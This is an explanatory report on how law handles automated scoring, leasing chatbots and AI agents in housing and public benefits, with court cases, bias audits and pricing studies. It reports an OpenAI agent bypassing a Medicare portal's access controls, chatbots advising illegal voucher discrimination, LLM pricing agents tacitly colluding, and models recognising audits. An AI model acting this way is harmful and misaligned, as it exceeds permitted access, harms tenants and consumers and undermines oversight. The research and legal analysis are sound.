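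The obvious way around Article 22 is to have one company calculate a score and another company's employee act on it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this arrangement in December 2023. A woman had been refused a loan because of a score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA gave her only general information, citing trade secrecy. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

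The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise nobody would have to explain the result, because the agency would say it had decided nothing and the bank would not know how the score worked. In a 2025 case involving Dun & Bradstreet's Austrian business, the court added that a company must give people an understandable account of how it used their data. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the details to a regulator or court, which decides what to disclose.

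The SCHUFA ruling is nearly the opposite of the CrimSAFE ruling, in which the landlord's choices protected the vendor. The cases differ in that CrimSAFE applied the landlord's own rule, while SCHUFA's score resembles SafeRent's. But the European test depends on how much the user relies on the score in practice, the same question the Justice Department wanted the Connecticut court to examine. A European vendor cannot protect itself just by pointing out that its customer was free to ignore the result.

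The ruling applies less clearly to welfare fraud scores. In Smart Check, an officer looked at each flagged application before an investigation began. A claimant would have to show that the officer relied heavily on the flag, and that an investigation alone affects a person as seriously as a refused loan. The second claim seems plausible for someone who faces a home visit.

### Attempts to override state laws

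The federal government has tried to block state AI laws without replacing them with comparable federal rules. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws as part of a budget bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

President Trump then issued an executive order on December 11, 2025, that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticized Colorado's 2024 act, claiming it might force models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. A White House proposal followed in March 2026. GLACIS (2026), a company that sells AI compliance services, points out that only Congress or a court can override a state law, and neither had done so by June. Colorado's own legislature replaced the 2024 act, although LawFuel thinks federal pressure was part of the background.

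The federal government has other ways to put pressure on these laws. The CFPB's view that the FCRA overrides many state credit-reporting laws could threaten rules on screening reports, and the April 2025 order on disparate impact directed the attorney general to look for state discrimination laws that conflict with federal law. New Jersey's regulations look more exposed to that order than to the federal effort against AI laws, since they also apply to decisions made without software.

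### Cost and the patchwork

Companies object that they cannot run a national business under dozens of different rules. Morgan Lewis advises landlords to match each ordinance's start date to every property and to test each product against every local definition, because a program that satisfies the federal decree may still break a city's ban. That work is an expense for a manager like Greystar, and perhaps a bigger one for a small owner with no legal department. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many technology companies worried the costs of Colorado's 2024 act would drive businesses out of the state. The act never took effect, so there is no evidence on whether businesses would have left.

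The differences between these bans are less of a problem for rent software than they seem. A program that uses only the landlord's own data should be legal under all of them, including New York's, so a vendor could sell one version everywhere. That version would probably price new buildings less well, and landlords would lose the benefit of knowing what competitors charge, but these drawbacks come from the bans themselves, not from the differences between them.

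The argument against a patchwork of state laws is stronger for screening and other individual decisions, where Colorado, California and New Jersey have different requirements. But screening vendors already sell highly adjustable products such as CrimSAFE, and SafeRent agreed to treat voucher holders differently from other applicants. Adding a notice or an appeal for one state is a similar change. A single national standard would be cheaper, but the 2025 proposal would have removed the state rules for ten years without creating one.

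### Systems these laws do not reach

Most US states have no law on automated decisions that covers tenant scoring. Vendors there can sell a new score without testing it for accuracy or racial gaps, and rejected applicants can rely only on the FHA, the FCRA and general state law. The EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses does not include tenant selection by private landlords, but it does include assessing creditworthiness, which might cover tenant scores. Article 22 of the GDPR still applies if the landlord relies heavily on the score.

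Older government programs are another gap in these laws. The EU AI Act does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so it might not apply to a European version of MiDAS, the Arkansas formula or a questionnaire that adds up points. California's privacy rules do not bind public agencies. American benefits claimants still mostly depend on due process, which may not protect a homeless person on a waiting list.

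The rent laws do not cover landlords who share no vendor or confidential data but whose programs learn to keep prices high. California's statute applies only if a method has at least two users, and most city bans apply only if it uses nonpublic data. New York's definition might cover a program that gathers other landlords' rents on its own, but Caproni blocked the part of the law that applies to landlords.

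## Chatbots and AI agents in leasing and city services

SafeRent and CrimSAFE sent their results to a landlord, who then dealt with the applicant. A chatbot talks to the applicant directly, and an AI agent can also order a report, book a viewing or send a refusal. Two early chatbots only answered questions, but they still caused problems under housing law.

### The leasing assistant at Harbor Group

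Elizabeth Richardson, a Black woman with a housing voucher, inquired through the property website Trulia about renting at Northgate Crossing Apartments in Wheeling, a Chicago suburb. The building's manager, Harbor Group Management, used an AI system from PERQ, an Indianapolis software company, to answer inquiries. According to The Daily Northwestern's *Illinois housing management companies to settle with Open Communities* (2024), the system told people who came through Trulia that there was a blanket policy against vouchers.

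Open Communities, a fair housing nonprofit in the Chicago suburbs, investigated and joined Richardson in suing Harbor Group, PERQ and others on September 25, 2023. It alleged that the program posed as a leasing assistant, detected voucher holders and told them about the ban. As in Louis's case, the federal claim was based on race. The Daily Northwestern's *Open Communities lawsuit alleges racial, income-based housing discrimination* (2023) cites the group's figure that 78% of voucher recipients in Illinois are Black.

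The parties settled in early 2024 through a consent decree, which PERQ also joined. Harbor Group agreed not to refuse voucher holders "based solely on their source of income", according to Evanston Now's *Fair housing group wins voucher discrimination settlement*. It also agreed to two years of monitoring and fair housing training for its employees nationwide. The payment is confidential. Because the agreement says "solely", Harbor Group can still refuse a voucher holder over a weak credit record, which is what Mary Louis complained about with SafeRent.

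A receptionist reading out the same policy would have created the same legal problem. The software made the policy easier to prove because it gave inquirers the same answer in writing. But it also turned people away before they applied, so no screening company produced a report and nobody owed them an adverse action notice. A renter who moved on to the next listing would never have appeared in the statistics in a fair housing case.

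In Washington, DC, too, a settlement over alleged discrimination against voucher holders covered Entrata, a national property management software company, as well as owners and managers, according to the D.C. Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Schwalb Announces Resolution in Housing Voucher Discrimination Lawsuit*.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

In 2023 New York City launched a chatbot, built on Microsoft's cloud platform, to answer business owners' questions. Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested it the next year. VICE's *Zohran Mamdani Discontinues NYC's Troubled Chatbot* recounts that it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with vouchers and told employers they could take part of their workers' tips. The city's human rights law forbids landlords to discriminate by lawful source of income, so the advice to landlords encouraged them to break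 the law.

The city kept the chatbot running after the reporters published their findings. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) quotes an earlier remark by Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business services, that government could not lose people's trust "even one time".

Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor in January 2026, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). He decided to shut it down and put its cost at about half a million dollars. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reported on January 30 that the city had no date yet for removing it, and VICE later described it as discontinued. The chatbot was a small part of MyCity, a project to bring the city's services together online. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New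 York City Office of Technology and Innovation* found that officials had managed the project poorly and spent $100 million on it.

A landlord who followed the chatbot's advice would still have broken the law, and the rejected tenant could sue the landlord. The tenant would have much more trouble suing the city, because the chatbot made no decision about the tenant. A landlord or employer who paid a penalty after relying on the chatbot would also struggle to sue the city, since courts rarely hold governments to mistaken advice from their employees.

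### What agents do in 2026

The best independent evidence on leasing concerns the search for a home. Renters can now look through Zillow's listings inside ChatGPT, and a large Latin American housing marketplace uses a language model to reorder its search results. *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum* (Lo, 2026) cites a company study that found the reordering raised scheduled visits by 4.8%. Lo points out that visits can rise even if the model leaves out the cheapest suitable home, because renters can't visit a listing they never saw.

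Pricing agents exist in retail. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that connect to a seller's inventory and pricing systems and prepare price changes for a person to approve. An agent that checked pay slips or negotiated lease renewals would need similar access to a landlord's records. Independent studies of how well agents do either job are hard to find, so claims about their performance rest mostly on statements from the companies selling them.

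Benefit offices have a stronger financial reason to automate. Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia have bought AI tools that flag possible problems in applications to SNAP, the federal food aid program, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (2026). Democratic lawmakers in Florida questioned their state's plan to use AI to review recipients, according to WLRN's *Democratic lawmakers raise questions over state plans to use AI* (2026). States are also using AI to process unemployment claims, court cases and permits, according to PYMNTS's *State Governments Turn to AI to Do the Grunt Work* (2026).

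President Trump's 2025 tax and spending law will eventually make most states pay part of the cost of SNAP benefits if at least 6% of their payments are wrong. Their share will be 5%, 10% or 15%, depending on the error rate. The national rate was 10.62% in fiscal year 2025, high enough for the 15% share. A state with that error rate and $2 billion a year in benefits would owe $300 million.

The rate counts overpayments and underpayments, most of them unintentional, but not wrongful refusals, which the federal government measures separately. A state could therefore lower its bill by asking applicants whose eligibility is in doubt for so many documents that some eligible people give up. An AI tool that catches a caseworker's arithmetic mistake would help recipients as well as the state, so its effect depends largely on what staff do when it flags a case. Marketplace's *States are betting on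 AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) also warned that automating the search for errors carries risks, since applicants often make mistakes because the process is confusing. Michigan's MiDAS system has already treated honest mistakes as fraud.

### Audits of language models

Researchers have tested language models on several steps of the search for a home, mostly by changing one detail at a time, as Lighthouse did with Rotterdam's fraud model.

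In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026), Samad, Lam and colleagues at the National Fair Housing Alliance tested seven AI models for steering, which means directing people toward or away from neighborhoods because of a protected trait. They asked each model to suggest five zip codes for a homebuyer in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York. The prompt described the buyer as Black, Hispanic or white, or did not mention race. For every city and group, at least one model favored areas with more residents of the buyer's own race. Adding a preference, such as safety or walkability, usually increased the number of models that steered. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, were already old by 2026.

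Lo tested newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic on a narrower task. Each of 150 invented New York renters had a budget, a commute limit and a minimum number of bedrooms, and the model picked from 120 real listings. Lo varied clues to the renter's identity, including whether the renter had a voucher. Changing these clues made no statistically significant difference in 47 of 48 comparisons, and the exception slightly favored voucher holders. The two results can both be right, because a model choosing from anywhere in a city has to rely on what it has learned about neighborhoods, while Lo's models only had to compare listings.

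Lo did find a problem that affected everyone. For 39% of the recommended apartments, the same list contained one that was cheaper, closer to work and at least as large, typically for $900 a month less. That percentage ranged from 18% to 51% depending on the makeup of the list. The models' answers included the cheapest suitable listing 94% of the time when there were ten to choose from, but only 54% of the time when there were eighty. Discrimination law provides no remedy for a renter who gets the same poor advice as everyone else.

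*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on mortgage decisions. The models judged 8,373 real applications from neighborhoods with large minority populations and a copy of each one, moved to a mostly white neighborhood with a similar income level. Three of the models refused the originals significantly more often. The largest gap was for Hispanic areas in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the originals and 34.0% of the copies. The fourth model showed almost no gap in its decisions, but it gave more reasons for refusing the same applicant in a minority area. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably help and sometimes widened the gap.

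The prompts stated the neighborhood's percentage of minority residents, which a careful lender would leave out, so the figures probably overstate what a well-designed product would do. An audit's design can also produce a misleading result. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple tests. The models nearly always identified an obvious audit as one. Appearing first in a list helped a candidate as much as any demographic difference the study measured.

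Most of these tests examine a single answer, but *AgentFairBench* (2026) covers agents that act over several steps and measures their requests for more information. A leasing agent could approve Black and white applicants at equal rates but ask Black applicants for an extra pay slip, and some of them would lose the apartment while looking for the slip.

Language models did badly at ranking homeless households for help, a task for which Los Angeles used a questionnaire. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) took assessments of homeless households in St. Louis from 2021 to 2024 and had models compare the households in pairs to rank them. The rankings changed from one run to the next, differed between models and disagreed with the VI-SPDAT scores. They also predicted caseworkers' choices less well than the scores did. Newer models may be more consistent. A ranking that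 changes while the facts stay the same would be hard to reconcile with the "ascertainable standards" that *Holmes* required for New York's public housing.

### An outside agent in a Medicare portal

Public agencies also have to deal with AI agents they did not buy. In June 2026 an agent run by OpenAI got into the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It was working on a health research task, according to Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026). Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it opened both public and non-public files. It bypassed the portal's access controls to do so, according to Open Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (2026).

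The public learned of the breach in September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to disclose it (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and the government ordered a forensic investigation. *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) describes emails and texts that show officials in Canberra were slow too.

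The portal provides statistics and does not decide anyone's claim, but an AI leasing agent could cause a similar breach that does more harm to one person. If a landlord tells it to find out everything it can about an applicant, it might get past a weak barrier on a court website and read a sealed eviction case. The TransUnion order requires that company to keep sealed cases out of its reports, but it does not cover an agent that fetches the file itself. The US law on computer break-ins generally punishes intentional access, and the landlord may not have known about the barrier. If the landlord then refused the applicant, the applicant would probably never learn why.

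### Language models that set prices

The most worrying evidence on agents and rent comes from simulated markets. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms for 300 rounds. In each round, each copy set a price, then saw both prices and its own sales and profit. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention cooperation. The copies could communicate only through their prices.

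Prices settled above the competitive level in both versions of the experiment, each run 21 times. When the instructions emphasized profit, the firms earned almost as much as a monopoly would. When the instructions also pointed out that a lower price usually sells more, prices were lower. The researchers then restarted the simulations from partway through and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which made it charge more. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they report that the results hold with GPT-5.2.

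Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek-R1 in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* to test what happens when competing agents are less alike. A "patient" agent aims for long-term profit, while a short-sighted one aims only for profit in the current round.

| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
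| One with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

The choice of model also affects how much pricing agents collude. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran markets of four firms using the cheapest models from four companies. When the same model ran all four firms, they captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would earn with Claude, 72% with Gemini and 24% with DeepSeek. The GPT firms captured none, but only because they charged even more than a monopoly would and lost customers. A market with one firm per model was significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Bichler and colleagues found that the setup can matter more than the model. Agents that set a price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices kept prices high, while agents that worked from summaries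 of their own profits and updated their prices less often moved toward competition.

Collusion should be harder in apartment rentals than in these markets. A landlord learns from a price only when an apartment is empty, and may not see competitors' discounts. Keppo and colleagues' result on unequal data suggests that hiding such details helps renters, which supports the RealPage decree's limits on nonpublic data. Many cities also have far more than five landlords. But a program that updates rents every night would complete 300 rounds in ten months, and a few large managers can dominate one neighborhood.

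### One application, from inquiry to refusal

In an invented example, the owner of a 100-apartment building licenses a leasing agent from a vendor, which runs it on another company's language model. The owner's only instruction to the agent is to obey the law and fill empty apartments with tenants who will pay reliably. Dana Reyes writes at 8 p.m. about a one-bedroom apartment. The agent quotes a rent, books a viewing and asks for her pay slips. It orders a screening report and also searches the county court's website, where it finds an eviction case from two years ago that the court dismissed. At 8:40 it cancels the viewing, emails Reyes a refusal and writes to the next person on the list. The owner later sees one line about the exchange in a weekly summary.

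In the CrimSAFE case, the Second Circuit relied on five decisions that the landlord had kept for itself.

| Decision | Who makes it in Reyes's case |
|---|---|
| Which records count, and for how long | The agent, from a general instruction |
| Who sees the full record | The agent; no employee opens it |
| What the report and the notice say | The agent writes the refusal |
| Whether to investigate further and send a notice | The agent |
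| Whether to accept the applicant | The agent |

CoreLogic escaped liability because these decisions came between its product and the refusal. No such decisions separate the vendor of Reyes's agent from the refusal, so under the same reasoning the refusal could count as the first step after the vendor's conduct. The vendor would reply that the owner chose to let the agent work alone, but that was a single choice made before Reyes applied, and it is a much weaker defense than the choices WinnResidential made. A vendor could strengthen its position by making the owner set the criteria and approve each refusal, as landlords did before.

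The owner's liability is in little doubt. In *Meyer v. Holley* (2003), the Supreme Court held that businesses are liable under the FHA for what their employees and agents do within their authority, and an owner who refuses people through software is still refusing them. The company behind the language model is better protected because the vendor's design and the owner's instruction both come after its work. That protection matters less than it seems, since Reyes could still sue the owner and the vendor.

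Reyes would have more trouble identifying a policy to challenge. Harbor Group's alleged ban was a single rule, but the agent that handled Reyes's application may weigh the same dismissed case differently for two applicants. The Second Circuit held that one employee's failure to follow written policies is not a policy that can support a disparate-impact claim, and the owner could argue that each refusal was likewise an isolated decision. Reyes's best answer is that the model and its instruction together are the policy, and that an expert can measure its effect by running a thousand applications through them. The FHA does not require the owner to run that test or the vendor to keep the old version of the agent, so that version may no longer exist by the time of a lawsuit.

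An agent also has an advantage over people because it earns no commission and can read every record in full. WinnResidential hid the full records from its on-site staff because it feared leasing commissions would influence them. A well-designed agent would have found that the court dismissed Reyes's case, or that Mikhail Arroyo's record was a pending shoplifting charge.

### Notices, reasons and appeals

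The FCRA's duty to send an adverse action notice already applies, and an agent can easily attach one to the refusal. But if the agent had refused Reyes solely because of what it found on the court website, the owner might not owe her a notice, because no screening company supplied a report. The vendor could count as a reporting company if it regularly gathers and evaluates information about applicants for landlords. It would then have to meet the FCRA's accuracy rules and let Reyes see her file. A vendor that only licenses software for the owner to run has a good argument that it is not a reporting company, which leaves a gap in the law.

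Agents can keep better records than leasing staff because the software can log every document it opens and every step it takes. Their explanations are less reliable than these logs. Lee treats pricing agents' written reasons as descriptive, because earlier research found that a model's stated reasoning need not match how it reached its answer. For Reyes, a log showing that the agent opened the court case is therefore better evidence than the agent's written explanation. An owner trying to justify a screening rule under the FHA has a reason to keep such logs, but neither that law nor the FCRA requires a private landlord to save them before a dispute arises. Colorado's new law should help applicants there learn what data the agent used.

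The right to dispute a report has a similar limit. Reyes can correct an error in a screening company's file, but if the agent misread her pay slip, the mistake is the owner's, and the FCRA gives her no way to dispute it. Even when she can dispute an error, the agent offers the apartment to someone else within minutes. The owner could just as easily set the agent to wait a day for her answer.

Most US renters have no right to appeal an automated decision to a person. One important exception comes from the Fair Housing Act, which requires landlords to make reasonable accommodations for disabled people. These can include waiving a screening rule. An owner whose AI agent automatically rejected every accommodation request would probably violate the Act, so a person has to review them.

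Legal protections are stronger in a benefit office. If an AI agent drafts a decision to end a family's food aid, due process and federal hearing rules still apply, and federal law requires public employees hired on merit to certify SNAP households. But a caseworker might approve drafts without reading them, so that a person makes the decision only on paper. In Michigan, staff involvement did not prevent wrong fraud findings.

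### Agreement between competitors

The agent also quoted Reyes a rent. If the vendor calculated it using confidential leases from competing buildings, the RealPage cases suggest that antitrust law already provides a claim. The RealPage decree's limits on automatic acceptance do not bind this vendor.

The case is harder if the agent asks the chatbots of nearby buildings about their rents. A renter could ask the same question, so collecting the answers is probably lawful. If the chatbots start exchanging messages about planned increases, a court might infer an agreement between the owners, even if no owner knew about the messages. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department antitrust official, said in a 2026 speech quoted by Fish and colleagues that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

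Existing law is poorly suited to cases where each agent learns not to undercut its rivals just by watching their advertised rents, because the owners have not agreed to anything. A regulator could still check the settings that Bichler and colleagues found important, such as whether an agent sees its rivals' past prices, but no antitrust rule requires an owner to choose the more competitive settings. If Keppo and colleagues' results carry over to rents, the danger is greatest in neighborhoods where two or three managers control most of the apartments.
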